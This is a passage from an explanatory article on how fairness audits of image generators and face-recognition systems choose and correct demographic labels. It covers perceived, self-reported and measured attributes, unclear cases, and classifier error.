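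Gaintseva and colleagues did include a Latino category, and their results for CLIP were far worse. CLIP agreed with each of two human annotators about race on only about half of the generated images. It mislabelled white people especially often, commonly as Latino or Asian. CLIP labelled as white 26% of the people whom OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled white in images from one generator, and 5% in images from another.

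The extra category can't explain the whole difference between this result and the 95.3%. The two tests also used different generators, and the EquiSteer prompts didn't mention race. The EquiSteer test compared CLIP's labels with those of viewers instead of with the prompts. But an auditor who had read only the first test would have badly overestimated how well CLIP can label the race of generated people in general.

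### How well people agree about generated faces

Two annotators from the researchers' lab labelled 600 images for the EquiSteer test, 200 each for gender, race and eyeglasses. They didn't know which images EquiSteer had altered, and could answer that they were uncertain.

| Comparison | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa between the two annotators | 0.98–1.00 | 0.71–0.73 |
| Agreement between the two annotators | 99–100% | 79–80% |
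| GPT-4o with the first annotator | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-4o with the second annotator | 99–100% | 83–86% |
| CLIP with either annotator | 97–100% | 48–55% |

The ranges cover the two generators. People from one lab may well share standards, so annotators from several countries could agree less often about race. The near-perfect agreement about gender also calls for some caution because the form's only definite answers were "male" and "female". Annotators might have disagreed more if they could have described a face as androgynous.

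Gaintseva and colleagues considered GPT-4o a good substitute for human annotators and used it to label about 1,600 images for each attribute and generator. This substitution seems reasonable for gender. For race, GPT-4o agreed with the first annotator more often than the second annotator did, so when the two people disagreed, its labels mostly matched the first one's. GPT-4o might have looked less reliable with a different pair of annotators.

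The choice of labeller changed the findings considerably. If the five racial groups were equally represented, each would make up 20% of the images. In one generator's ordinary images, the groups' shares differed from 20% by an average of 14.5 percentage points under CLIP's labels and 24.3 points under GPT-4o's. CLIP made the generator look more diverse by assigning many white people to other racial groups.

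GPT-4o also could not classify about a fifth of the images by race, and the comparison left these out. It could not classify gender for 4% of images from one generator and almost none from the other. Suppose each racial group made up 20% of the remaining four-fifths of a generator's images. Viewers might still call anywhere from 16% to 36% of all the images white, depending on how they would classify the missing fifth.

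### Similarity to people who identified themselves

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to base labels for generated faces on how real people identify. They used portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had reported their own race and gender. With CLIP, they converted each portrait into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the picture. They then averaged the embeddings for each of eight groups (women and men who identified as Asian, Black, Latino or white). They gave each generated picture the label of the group whose average was most similar to the picture's own embedding.

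They used these labels to study reward models, which score the quality of generated pictures and can help generators improve their output. The team used prompts that didn't mention race and adjusted the resulting pictures to score highly on a reward model called HPS. Of the pictures that started in a non-white group, 89% ended up in a white one. With another reward model, ImageReward, the figure was 76%.

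This method has two advantages. Its groups come from people's own answers, while FairFace's come from crowd workers' guesses. It also compares pictures with other pictures, so it doesn't rely on CLIP's representation of the word "white", which seems to have worked badly in the EquiSteer test.

The result is still an inferred label. It shows that a generated picture resembles portraits of people who identified as, say, Latina, which doesn't give the generated woman an ethnic identity. An embedding also represents the whole picture. The database contains standardised portraits, whereas the generated pictures show people at work, so clothing and background could influence which average is closest. The method has no "unclear" option either. If a face has a similarity of 0.71 to the average for Latino men and 0.70 to the average for white men, it counts as Latino, just as it would if the second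 figure were 0.40.

These weaknesses matter less for measuring change, because the team used the same method before and after each adjustment. When the team adjusted the pictures to get low scores instead of high ones, those in non-white groups mostly stayed non-white. This suggests that the reward models do push pictures towards a white appearance. It also makes another explanation less likely, which is that HPS is itself based on CLIP, so raising its score could simply move any picture's embedding in a direction that the method labels white. The exact percentages still depend on how the method handles borderline faces, and reporting how many faces were nearly equally close to two groups would have shown how much.

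### Skin colour in generated images

In a generated image of a dim room, a brown cheek could represent light skin in shadow or darker skin in better light. No one can check which is right, because neither the skin nor the lighting was real.

The Sora videos show how this could mislead an audit. Many app videos begin in a dark bedroom and end in sunlight as the person recovers. In the videos with a recovery, average brightness rose by 27% after the turning point. A program that calculated skin tone from pixels would probably rate the same figure's skin as lighter at the end than at the beginning. The app's videos were also brighter overall than those from the developer version, so auditors using the program might conclude that the app depicts lighter-skinned people even if the figures were identical.

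Viewers can allow for some of this, as they do with photographs, so perceived skin tone is the more useful label for most questions about generated people. Chakraborty and colleagues could calculate the typology angle for only 5–9% of their generated faces and didn't use it. They report that their method for reducing differences between pictures of men and women changed perceived skin tone in about half of the pairs, a side effect that an audit of gender alone would have missed.

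### Why more women than men are "unclear"

Chakraborty and colleagues found that unclear faces can be very far from a random sample of all the faces, so leaving them out may do harm.

Google's Gemini, the main model used to check the pictures, classified every ordinary image from the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 as the requested gender. The team then gave a second model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, 800 of the generator's images. Half were ordinary, and half were made with the team's correction method, which starts with the average of the "man" and "woman" prompts and then switches to the requested prompt, so that the man and the woman end up in similar poses.

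| Requested gender | Unclear in ordinary images | Unclear after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 13% | 21% |
| Man | 1% | 0.5% |

Claude never labelled a face as a man's when a woman had been requested, or the reverse. A general readiness to answer "unclear" would explain why Claude gave that answer more often than Gemini, but not why nearly all the faces it called unclear were women's. The pictures of women may have had weaker gender cues, or Claude may have required more evidence before labelling somebody a woman. The increase after the correction fits the first explanation, since the method also somewhat weakened cues such as long hair and cosmetics. No human annotators took part, so it isn't known how many of these women's faces would have been unclear to people.

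Suppose an auditor who doesn't know the prompts labels these images with Claude and drops the unclear ones. Each set had 200 requested men and 200 requested women. Among the ordinary images, 198 men and 174 women would remain, so the audit would report that 53% of the people were male. After the correction, 199 men and 158 women would remain, and the reported share would rise to 56%. The correction would appear to have reduced the number of women, although the generator received the same number of requests for women both times.

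### How to count the unclear cases

An auditor can avoid this error by reporting how much the result could change if the unclear faces had definite labels. Suppose annotators read 550 of 1,000 generated portraits of engineers as male, 300 as female and 150 as unclear.

| Treatment of the 150 unclear portraits | Male share |
|---|---|
| Dropped | 550 / 850 = 64.7% |
| Kept, none counted as male | 550 / 1,000 = 55% |
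| Kept, all counted as male | 700 / 1,000 = 70% |

Dropping the unclear portraits amounts to assuming that they would divide between male and female in the same proportion as the clear ones. That assumption could be wrong. If only 2 in 28 of the unclear portraits came from requests for men, as with Claude's labels for the ordinary images above, about 11 of the 150 would count as male. The male share would then be 56%, nearly nine percentage points lower than the figure from the clear portraits alone.

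The range from 55% to 70% requires no assumption about how the unclear portraits would divide. Although it is wide, an auditor can still report that most of the portraits look male, since this holds however the unclear ones are treated. The auditor can't claim that the male share exceeds 60%. The range covers only the uncertainty from unclear faces, so errors among the 850 definite labels need a separate correction.

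For photographs of real people whose gender is either male or female, the true share lies in this range if the definite labels are right. Generated portraits have no true share, so the range describes how viewers might label them if they had to choose. The most faithful summary is then the original breakdown, with 55% read as male, 30% as female and 15% as unclear.

Reporting all three numbers matters most when an auditor compares generators. Suppose a second generator produces 620 portraits that annotators read as male, 350 they read as female and 30 they find unclear. If the auditor drops the unclear portraits, the second generator's male share is 63.9%, slightly lower than the first generator's 64.7%. If the auditor keeps them in the total but doesn't count them as male, the second generator's share is higher, at 62% compared with 55%. The second generator's full range, from 62% to 65%,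 lies inside the first generator's, so the auditor can't tell from these labels which generator portrays more men.

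## Which attribute an audit should measure

An audit is useful only if its labels record the right attribute, and researchers disagree about which one that is. Some favour perceived attributes, some self-reports and some physical measurements, while others think nobody should infer demographics from faces at all. They disagree partly because they have different harms in mind.

### Harm that depends on appearance

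Airbnb began studying race on its site after guests reported that hosts had turned them away because of their skin colour. Its Project Lighthouse, launched in 2020, compares how US guests of different perceived races fare when they try to book. Basu, Berman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data*, explain why the company chose perceived race. Their argument is roughly this:

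1. Discrimination generally results from one person's perception of another.
2. A host who rejects a guest for seeming Black acts on that perception, however the guest identifies.
3. So an audit of this kind of discrimination should group guests by perceived race.

The same reasoning applies to stereotyped images. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* cites user studies in which skewed images changed people's beliefs about how common different groups really are. Viewers could only have formed those beliefs from how the people in the images looked.

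For Lighthouse, Airbnb sends guests' first names and profile photos to an outside organisation, where people judge each guest's race. Airbnb doesn't let them use algorithms because it wanted civil rights and privacy groups to scrutinise face-based methods first, and because it found that an existing method based on surnames and addresses wasn't accurate enough.

The labels are sensitive, so Airbnb tries to ensure that its own staff can't link them to particular guests. It removes account numbers and makes each booking record identical to several others. For example, a guest with one rejection and a guest with two may both appear with 1.5. When everyone with the same record has the same race label, anyone who knows a guest's booking history could work out that guest's label, so a program randomly changes one of the labels. In simulations, this anonymisation increased the smallest effect an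 experiment could reliably detect by up to 20%, which a larger sample can offset. *Measuring Data Quality for Project Lighthouse* (Bloomston, Burke and colleagues, 2025) reports that Airbnb has since extended the tool beyond bookings, and describes how it checks whether anonymised data are still good enough for each new analysis.

According to Fortune (2022), the results for 2021 came from a random sample of 750,000 reservation requests. Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) compares them with results for 2023:

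| Perceived race | Successful bookings, 2021 | Successful bookings, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |
| White | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Gap | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |

The gap nearly halved, but the ratio of failure rates fell much less. Guests perceived as Black failed to book 1.46 times as often as guests perceived as white in 2021, and 1.37 times as often in 2023. Hosts' decisions about individual requests don't account for the whole gap. Airbnb had found that guests perceived as Black or Latino were less likely to have reviews, and guests with reviews are more likely to succeed in booking.

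The main objection to perceived labels is that it's unclear whose perception should count. Annotators in India and the United States can see the same face differently, and neither group may see it as a host in Ohio does. In Lighthouse, annotators also see different information from hosts. They see a guest's name and photo, while a host deciding on a request sees the first name but not the photo, because Airbnb had already stopped showing hosts the photo before they confirmed a booking. Suppose hosts reject 10% of guests whose names they read as Black and 5% of everyone else. If only 60% of the guests whom annotators label Black have such names, and none of those labelled white do, the audit will find rejection rates of 8% and 5%, a gap of three percentage points instead of five.

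An auditor can answer much of this objection by choosing annotators who resemble the relevant viewers and showing them what those viewers saw. To study hosts' decisions about requests, the auditor would show annotators only the guests' names. For reviews, showing both names and photos makes more sense, because a host who writes a review has often met the guest.

### Asking the people in the pictures

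Andrews and colleagues base their case for self-report on research ethics, including respect for people's autonomy. People know things about themselves that a photograph doesn't show. A stranger who labels them without asking assumes their appearance determines who they are, and a wrong label can cause psychological harm. Supporters of self-report can also argue that people have a right to equal treatment as members of a group even if they don't look typical of it, so an audit meant to protect the group should include them.

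Andrews and colleagues recommend asking people for their exact age at the time of the picture, their pronouns and the regions their ancestors came from. People should be able to choose several categories, answer in their own words or decline to answer. They should also answer separately for each picture, because a person's identity can change between pictures.

Collecting photographs and self-reports from consenting people is expensive. Andrews and colleagues cite a collection of 62,000 photographs of objects, with no personal information, that cost $1.08 per image. At that price, replacing the roughly 108 million images of people in LAION-400M, a collection of web images, would cost about $116 million. Photographs of consenting people with self-reports would presumably cost more. Some people will also refuse to take part. Andrews and colleagues mention African Americans' historical mistrust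 of clinical research and the stigma some women face if they are photographed. If those who refuse differ from those who agree, the audit's results apply only to the volunteers. Ethnic categories also change over time and between countries, so two people who tick the same box may mean different things by it.

The cost matters less for performance audits, because a test set can be far smaller than a training set. The British police software test needed only 401 subjects. Andrews and colleagues suggest that organisations pool resources. They also consider ancestry more stable and less confusing than race, and point out that staying out of a dataset doesn't protect anyone from a system that misjudges them. This is a good reason to take part, but it doesn't help an auditor correct for people who refuse.

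Self-reports can also be the wrong labels even when everybody answers. If hosts take a Latina guest for white, they won't reject her for being Latina. Counting her among the Latino guests would understate the discrimination against guests whom hosts do recognise as Latino.

### Measuring what the camera sees

Andrews and colleagues also argue that race and gender may not be the best criteria for testing computer vision. A camera responds to light and a face recogniser processes the resulting pixels, so when either works badly for some people, the immediate cause is physical, such as their skin, their hair or the lighting. People of the same race vary widely in these features, so an auditor looking for the fault should measure them directly. Andrews and colleagues suggest recording skin colour, eye colour, hair type, height and weight in addition to self-reports.

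The people harmed by a failure often belong to a particular social group, and an audit that groups people by a physical measurement can partly hide this. Suppose a face recogniser's training data included few Black people, and it falsely matches 4% of Black people and 1% of everyone else, whatever their skin tone. An auditor measures skin lightness perfectly and divides the test subjects into a darker half, 60% of whom are Black, and a lighter half, 20% of whom are Black. The false match rates will be 2.8% and 1.6%. The audit therefore shows a gap of 1.2 percentage points instead of 3, and wrongly suggests that skin tone is the cause.

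The auditor also has to guess in advance which physical features matter, while a comparison between ethnic groups can reveal a problem caused by a feature nobody thought to measure. But an engineer can't tell from a gap between ethnic groups alone what to repair. The best reply to the objection is to collect both kinds of label where possible, using ethnicity to find out who is affected and physical traits to look for the cause.

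### The case against inferring demographics

Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, argues that designers should not build or use software that infers gender. The argument can be put in three steps:

1. A person's gender depends on self-knowledge. Trans people's lives show that a gender assigned by others can be wrong.
2. Gender recognition software assigns people a gender from outside, without asking them.
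3. So the software is incompatible with respect for trans people, however accurate it becomes.

Keyes calls it "a contradiction in terms" for a system to include trans people while deciding their gender without their consent. Training the system on more pictures of trans people would therefore not remove the objection.

Keyes reviewed 58 papers about gender recognition from leading computer vision journals and conferences. About 95% treated gender as binary, and 72% treated it as unchangeable. Another 12 papers used gender recognition software to study people, mostly on social networks, and none mentioned the limits of its model of gender. Keyes also describes proposals for software that would alert an operator when somebody of the "wrong" gender entered a toilet. For a trans person, a mistake could lead to a confrontation with the police.

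Also in 2018, Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham, in *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?*, interviewed 13 transgender people, three of whom worked in technology. All had serious concerns, and none could think of a benefit to the people whose gender the software would infer. Seven thought that being misgendered by a machine would be worse than being misgendered by a person, in some cases because computers seem more objective. Three thought it would be equally bad, and three less bad. The interviewers asked about marketing, security and robots rather than audits. Someone who objects to a billboard guessing their gender might or might not accept a researcher doing so to find out whether the billboard works badly for trans people.

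A related objection is that inference makes contested categories look natural. A "race" column that gives every face one of seven labels makes race look like a physical property with seven values. Other researchers may reuse the column without knowing how the categories were chosen.

The usual reply is that nobody can detect a disparity between groups without knowing who belongs to them. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020) interviewed 38 people from 26 organisations, most of them at technology companies, about their work on fairness. Almost all said a lack of demographic data was a serious obstacle. One product manager said people asked about race every time the team did an assessment. Companies that collected their own data usually had gender and age, but few had data on race outside employment, healthcare and some financial services, so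 most of the interviewees didn't test their systems for racial bias.

This reply shows that audits need labels, but not that anyone should infer them. Andrus and colleagues don't argue for simply making demographic data easier to collect, and Keyes doesn't oppose audits. Keyes recommends using gender information that people have disclosed themselves, and calls for testing leading gender classifiers on pictures of trans people. Keyes also argues that errors falling disproportionately on one population amount to discrimination, and a performance audit is how one would find such errors. The two sides could therefore agree about any audit whose subjects can report their own demographic attributes, but they disagree about photographs of people whom nobody can ask.

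### Labelling 200 million people

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* assigned perceived gender and race labels to about 200 million people detected in the dataset's photographs. Three vision-language models first labelled samples of several million pictures. Classifiers trained almost entirely on the pictures where all three models agreed then labelled the whole collection.

The team warns that this process risks "potentially reifying transient human biases into a seemingly objective ground truth". It argues that the labels are needed to find out where AI models learn their stereotypes. Researchers must request the gender and race labels and accept terms that prohibit surveillance, predictive policing and commercial profiling. The team also thinks future datasets should let people self-identify where possible.

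The labels helped the team find a link between perceived race and crime-related captions that would otherwise have been hard to detect. The team searched the captions for 63 words connected with crime, such as "thief" and "terrorist". Among the pictures with these captions, the share showing people labelled Middle Eastern was about three times as high as in the whole collection, the share showing people labelled Black was about 1.5 times as high, and the share showing people labelled white was 22% lower. Perceived race is a sensible label here, because a model trained on these pictures learns to associate words with appearances.

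The warning is still justified because the team trained its classifiers on pictures that all three models agreed about, which mostly show people who look typical of a category. The race classifier's training pictures also came from searches for captions that mentioned particular countries and groups, so it may have learned to rely on clothing or surroundings. If it labels soldiers in a desert as Middle Eastern partly because of the desert, some of the association with crime words could come from the labelling.

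Two people checked the labels on 648 images. For race, the kappa between the two checkers was 0.65, and the classifier's average kappa with them was 0.64, so the classifier agreed with the checkers about as well as they agreed with each other. Neither level of agreement was especially high. More than half the people in the collection were labeled "unclear" for race, so the labels are better suited to finding large patterns than to describing everyone in it.

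Keyes's objection applies to these labels, since nobody in the photographs agreed to them. But refusing to label the pictures wouldn't stop companies from training models on them. The strongest argument for the labels is that the team published statistics about groups, restricted access to the individual labels, and studied a question about appearance. That argument would be much weaker if someone used the same labels to decide which advertisements a person sees.

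### False matches in police face search

Suppose the police search a database for a suspect's face, and the software returns an innocent man. The main question for the public is whether this happens more often to some ethnic groups than to others. Self-reported ethnicity is the best target attribute here, because the man can suffer the consequences whether or not he looks typical of his group. An auditor can recruit test subjects and ask them their ethnicity, as the British testers did, instead of inferring it.

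An auditor who wants to know why the software fails should measure skin lightness or another physical trait. If the performance gap between ethnic groups disappears among people with the same skin lightness, skin tone is a plausible cause, provided the measurements are accurate. If the gap remains, the developers should look at other features and at who was in the training data.

Perceived ethnicity matters at a later stage, when an officer usually has to decide whether the man returned by the search is the suspect. The officer may be quicker to accept a match for a man who looks Black. To test this, an auditor could show officers pairs of similar-looking faces and compare their decisions by the perceived ethnicity of the people shown. A complete audit of face search could therefore use three kinds of label without contradiction.

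### An image generator asked for chief executives

If the prompt doesn't specify gender or race, an auditor can only study how the executives in the generated images look. Their appearance is also the right thing to study, since the images can influence viewers only through what they see. The annotators should resemble the generator's users. If those users live in several countries, the auditor should report the results for each country separately.

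Keyes's main argument applies only weakly here, because the auditor is not overruling any pictured person's self-knowledge. The audit could still make the categories look natural, particularly if the auditor trains a classifier that others could later run on real people. Using human annotators instead would avoid the risk of such reuse.

The auditor still needs to decide what the shares should be. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* distinguishes audits that aim for equal shares from those that aim to match real statistics. It cites a study in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within 5% of US workforce figures.

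Workforce statistics generally record how workers identify, or how someone in their household describes them, while the labels on generated pictures record how people look. Suppose that of 1,000 real chief executives, 60 identify as Latino and 940 as white. At the rates Feliciano found for dating profiles, strangers would label about 48 of the Latinos and 56 of the white people as Latino, or 10% of the total. A generator that reproduced the executives' appearance perfectly would seem to show too many Latinos compared with the official figure of 6%. For a fair comparison, the annotators who label the generated pictures should also label photographs of real executives.

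### A camera that underexposes dark skin

An audit for a suspected fault of this kind should measure skin lightness. This requires no demographic inference, so people who object to such inference should find the test acceptable.

Using race instead could lead the auditor to misidentify the cause of a disparity. Andrews and colleagues note that the cameras people use may be correlated with their demographics. Suppose a cheap phone underexposes 20% of its pictures and an expensive one 5%, regardless of who is in them. If 60% of Black users and 20% of white users have the cheap phone, 14% of Black users' pictures will be too dark, compared with 8% of white users' pictures. This gap may well matter to the people affected, but neither phone underexposes dark skin more often than light skin. An auditor can rule out this explanation by photographing everyone with the same phone in the same light.

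If the camera is faulty, self-reported race is relevant to the consequences. A university that uses webcams to check students' identities before an exam may want to know whether Black students are locked out more often, whatever the technical reason.

### Matching the question to the attribute

The table gives the target attribute for these questions and several others from face-based audits.

| Audit question | Target attribute | Who or what supplies it |
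|---|---|---|
| Do hosts reject guests because of their race? | Perceived race | People like the hosts, shown what the hosts saw |
| Does police face search wrongly match some ethnic groups more often? | Self-reported ethnicity | Consenting test subjects |
| Does skin tone explain those false matches? | Measured skin lightness | A colorimeter |
| Do officers accept false matches more readily for some groups? | Perceived ethnicity | People like the officers, shown the same pictures |
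| Does a camera underexpose dark skin? | Measured skin lightness | A colorimeter |
| Does a gender classifier fail for trans or non-binary people? | Self-reported gender | Consenting test subjects |
| Does an age check let some groups of minors through more often? | Recorded date of birth, plus self-reported group | Birth records and the test subjects |
| Whom does a generator show as chief executives? | Perceived gender and race | People like the generator's users |
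| Does a generator depict men and women differently when asked for each? | Requested gender | The prompt |
| Which groups appear with crime-related captions in a web dataset? | Perceived race | Annotators, or a classifier checked against them |

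## How labelling error changes an audit's result

An auditor who has chosen the right target attribute will still get some labels wrong. If 3% of the labels are wrong, the figure for a small group can be off by much more than 3%, and mistakes in opposite directions won't necessarily cancel out. The error is larger if the audited system makes the same mistakes as the labeller.

### Counting with an imperfect classifier

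Suppose an auditor runs a gender classifier on a generator's portraits to find out what share of them show men. Let p be the true share (for generated portraits, the share that viewers would read as men), a the classifier's accuracy on men and b its accuracy on women. The classifier answers "male" when it reads a man correctly, which accounts for p·a of the portraits, and when it misreads a woman, which accounts for (1 − p)(1 − b). So:

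measured share = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b)

If 90% of the portraits show men and the classifier is 97% accurate on both groups, the measured share of men is 87.3% + 0.3% = 87.6%, which is only 2.4 percentage points too low. But the measured share of women is 12.4% instead of 10%, so women look 24% more common than they are. Out of 1,000 portraits, the classifier labels 27 men as women and only three women as men.

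When the two accuracies are equal, the measured share of an unbalanced set is always closer to 50% than the true share, so the generator looks fairer than it is. In practice the accuracies are often unequal. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, compared seven gender detectors with two annotators' labels for 6,000 generated images. All seven were less accurate on women. The last two columns below show the formula's results for four of these detectors, based on their accuracies.

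| Detector | Accuracy on men | Accuracy on women | Measured male share if truly 50% | Measured male share if truly 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 97.5% | 90.2% | 54% | 89% |
| FairFace | 98.7% | 88.3% | 55% | 90% |
| MiVOLO | 98.8% | 81.4% | 59% | 91% |
| Face++ | 98.1% | 77.1% | 61% | 91% |

FairFace would estimate the gender split almost exactly right for a generator that mostly depicts men, because the few men it labels as women offset the few women it labels as men. For a balanced generator, it would report a male majority that doesn't exist. An auditor who had validated FairFace only on the first generator wouldn't know about this error.

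Some detectors skip doubtful pictures to avoid mistakes, but this can make an audit's result less accurate. One version of CLIP in the same comparison answered only when its confidence was at least 90%. Its answers were 98% correct, but it skipped 81% of the pictures that the annotators could label by gender. It overstated one generator's gender bias by 27%, which moved that generator from least biased of the three to second most biased.

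### Correcting the count

An auditor who knows both accuracies can solve the formula for the true share:

true share = (measured share − (1 − b)) / (a + b − 1)

In the first example, this gives (87.6% − 3%) / 0.94 = 90%.

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, used this correction to build a method called CLEAM (Classifier Error-Aware Measurement). To get trusted labels for testing it, they paid crowd workers to label about 9,000 faces from each of two generators, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin. They also labelled about 2,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion.

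Crowd workers labelled 64.2% of the StyleGAN2 faces as women's. A classifier that was 94.7% accurate on women and 98.3% accurate on men put the share at 61.0%, a relative error of 4.98%. Correcting for classifier error with CLEAM raised the estimate to 63.8% and cut the relative error to 0.62%. A weaker classifier, about 86% accurate, put the share at 53.2%, so a generator that produced clearly more women's faces than men's looked nearly balanced. CLEAM raised that estimate to 63.6%.

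Collecting more pictures doesn't remove the bias that labelling error causes in the measured share. Teo and colleagues measured the share in 30 batches of 400 faces, and the first classifier's 95% confidence interval ran from 60.2% to 61.8%. This narrow interval excludes the true value because it accounts only for random variation in which faces the generator produced. CLEAM corrects both ends of the interval, giving 62.9% to 64.6%. The corrected interval is slightly wider because dividing by a + b − 1 also magnifies the sampling error. For a poor classifier with accuracies of 70% and 60%, the sampling error would more than triple.

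Teo and colleagues also looked back at earlier papers that claimed to have made generators fairer. The claimed improvements were 2.35%, 0.75% and 0.32%, the last from a method of their own, and all are smaller than the 4.98% error. This is a good reason for caution, but the comparison is a little harsh. If the same classifier, with the same accuracies, measures two generators, then:

measured difference = (a + b − 1) × true difference

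With the first classifier, a true difference of two percentage points would be measured as 1.86 points. The error shrinks the difference but doesn't hide or reverse it, so a small measured improvement could be real even if both of the shares being compared are wrong. This holds only if the classifier is equally accurate on both generators' faces. The differences in all three claims are too small to be reliable if its accuracy varies much between the generators.

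### What the correction assumes

CLEAM's ground truth is what crowd workers perceived, which is the right target for generated faces. For photographs of real people, the same correction would estimate what annotators would have said from a classifier's count, but it would not correct for any gap between perception and self-report. To estimate the self-reported share, an auditor would need to measure the classifier's accuracies against self-reports.

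The accuracies also have to be right for the images being audited. Teo and colleagues measured them on real photographs and found that they carried over well to generated images. This was a favourable case, because both generators, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, were trained on the same collection of celebrity photographs that supplied the test photographs.

A classifier's accuracy on one set of images doesn't always carry over well to another. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) used two versions of Stable Diffusion to generate front-facing photos of Asian, Black and white men and women, cropped the photos to the face and ran three gender classifiers on them. For the older version, 2.1, DeepFace classified 99.6% of the requested men as men but only 51.1% of the requested women as women. Most of these errors were probably DeepFace's rather than the generator's,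 because FairFace classified 96.8% of the same women as women.

If an auditor runs DeepFace on a set of such faces split evenly between men and women, it will label 74% of them as men. Applying the correction with the 97% accuracy that other researchers cite for DeepFace raises the estimate to 76%, slightly further from the true 50%.

### Can an error be too large to believe?

Auditors often defend an imperfect classifier by arguing that the effect they found is too large for its errors to explain. The 76.4% male share in *Newer Is Not Fairer* comes from DeepFace's labels for 8,000 pictures of people at work, generated with four versions of Stable Diffusion. The paper acknowledges that the classifier makes mistakes, but argues that only consistent, one-sided errors of "an implausible magnitude" could account for a share so far above 50%.

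If the pictures had shown 4,000 men and 4,000 women, and DeepFace had classified every man correctly, it would have had to misclassify 2,112 women, or 53% of them, to produce the audit's count. That error rate is far higher than DeepFace's published accuracy of 97% would suggest. But Doh and colleagues found that DeepFace misclassified 49% of women in faces from Stable Diffusion 2.1, one of the four versions in the audit.

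The defence must therefore rely on the audit's check of 50 randomly drawn pictures, in which one author agreed with DeepFace on 48. The 95% interval for the agreement rate runs from about 87% to 99%. If the set had been balanced and DeepFace had misread half the women, about 13 of the 50 labels should have been wrong, and the chance of finding two or fewer would have been less than one in 10,000. If the agreement rate were at the bottom of the interval and every wrong label were a woman read as a man, the true male share would be about 63%. So most of the pictures appear to show men, though the figure of 76.4% is much less certain than its published interval of 75.1% to 78.7% implies.

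This reasoning relies heavily on one person's judgement of 50 pictures. *Newer Is Not Fairer* doesn't mention whether the reviewer could see DeepFace's answers, which might have swayed the reviewer to agree with them in doubtful cases. Having two people review a few hundred pictures would have taken a day's work.

The two findings about DeepFace are hard to reconcile, but they come from different kinds of pictures. The pictures of people at work also showed hair, clothing and surroundings, which may have helped the classifier, the reviewer or both. Some may have shown no usable face. Lyu and colleagues found that people couldn't determine the gender of a single main subject in about 12% of pictures from three similar generators, usually because the picture showed several people, nobody at all or no visible face. *Newer Is Not Fairer* reports a face in every picture, but it used DeepFace in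 a mode that returns an answer even when the program detects no face.

Smaller findings in the same audit are less secure. In pictures of jobs that mostly women hold, such as librarian and florist, DeepFace labelled 57.6% of the people male. If the true split were even, DeepFace could have produced this result by misreading only 15% of the women. About 8% of the labels would then be wrong, and a check that found two errors in 50 can't rule that out. The published p-value of about 3 in 10²² can't rule it out either, because its calculation treats every label as correct.

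Labelling error is less likely to overturn the claim that these generators show too few women in such jobs. In the United States, 82% of social workers are women, while DeepFace labelled 22% of the social workers from Stable Diffusion 2.1 as women. Even if DeepFace missed women at the same rate as in Doh and colleagues' test, the corrected share would be about 43%, still far below 82%.

The audit's comparison between versions is its result most vulnerable to labelling error. The audit reports that the male share fell from 81.0% in SDXL to 70.1% in its successor, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Doh and colleagues found that DeepFace correctly recognised 51.1% of women in pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 76.5% in those from the newer 3.5 Medium. Suppose an older and a newer generator both depict 60% men. At those accuracies, DeepFace would report 79% for the older one and 69% for the newer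 one. The apparent improvement of ten percentage points would come entirely from DeepFace recognising more of the newer generator's women.

### Do angry prompts produce men?

*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* defends its labels more thoroughly. The study used eight generators to make 56,000 faces, some from a plain prompt for a person and some from prompts for a happy, sad, surprised, fearful, disgusted or angry person. The FairFace classifier labelled all the faces, and it labelled 57.6% of those from the plain prompt as male.

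The study also argues that its disparities are too large for classifier error to explain. The last column of the table shows the share of women FairFace would have had to misclassify for error alone to produce them, assuming that its labels for the plain prompt were correct and that the emotion did not change the true mix of men and women.

| Prompt | Labelled male | Women FairFace would have had to misread |
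|---|---|---|
| Happy | 57.7% | 0.2% |
| Fearful | 73.3% | 37% |
| Sad | 73.9% | 38% |
| Surprised | 79.5% | 52% |
| Disgusted | 90.8% | 78% |
| Angry | 95.4% | 89% |

Its second argument is that it mostly compares emotional prompts with the plain prompt, using the same classifier for both, so stable errors should largely cancel out. This follows from the formula for differences if the errors are stable, but with some classifiers they aren't. Doh and colleagues found that on faces from Stable Diffusion 2.1, DeepFace recognised 68.7% of happy women as women but only 11.3% of unhappy ones. If the generators had always depicted equal numbers of men and women, an audit with DeepFace would have reported about 66% men for happy faces and 94% for unhappy ones. This false effect of emotion on gender would have been about as large as the effect in the table.

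So the result depends on FairFace not having this weakness, and the team tested for it. They generated 4,000 faces for each emotion with prompts that named a gender, and FairFace correctly labelled at least 97% of the faces prompted as women under every emotion. On another 40,000 generated faces, FairFace's gender labels matched the prompts 99.2% of the time and DeepFace's 81.3%. These tests probably overstate FairFace's accuracy somewhat, because their prompts named a gender. Lyu and colleagues, whose prompts didn't, found FairFace only 88% accurate on women. But a 12% error rate on women is still far below 37%, so the finding that negative emotions produce more male faces looks solid.

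The study's racial findings depend on less reliable labels. FairFace classified only 70% of the requested white faces as white when they were happy, and 80% when they were disgusted. This difference could inflate the measured white share of disgusted faces relative to happy ones by up to ten percentage points. The measured share rose by much more, from 43% for happy faces to 81% for disgusted ones, so the direction of the change is credible, though its size is uncertain.

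### How wrong labels shrink a performance gap

In a performance audit, wrong labels put people into the wrong group, so each group's measured error rate mixes the true rates of both groups. Suppose a face recogniser fails for 1% of people in group A and 11% in group B, 10% of the people in each group have the other group's label, and the labelling errors are unrelated to the recogniser's failures.

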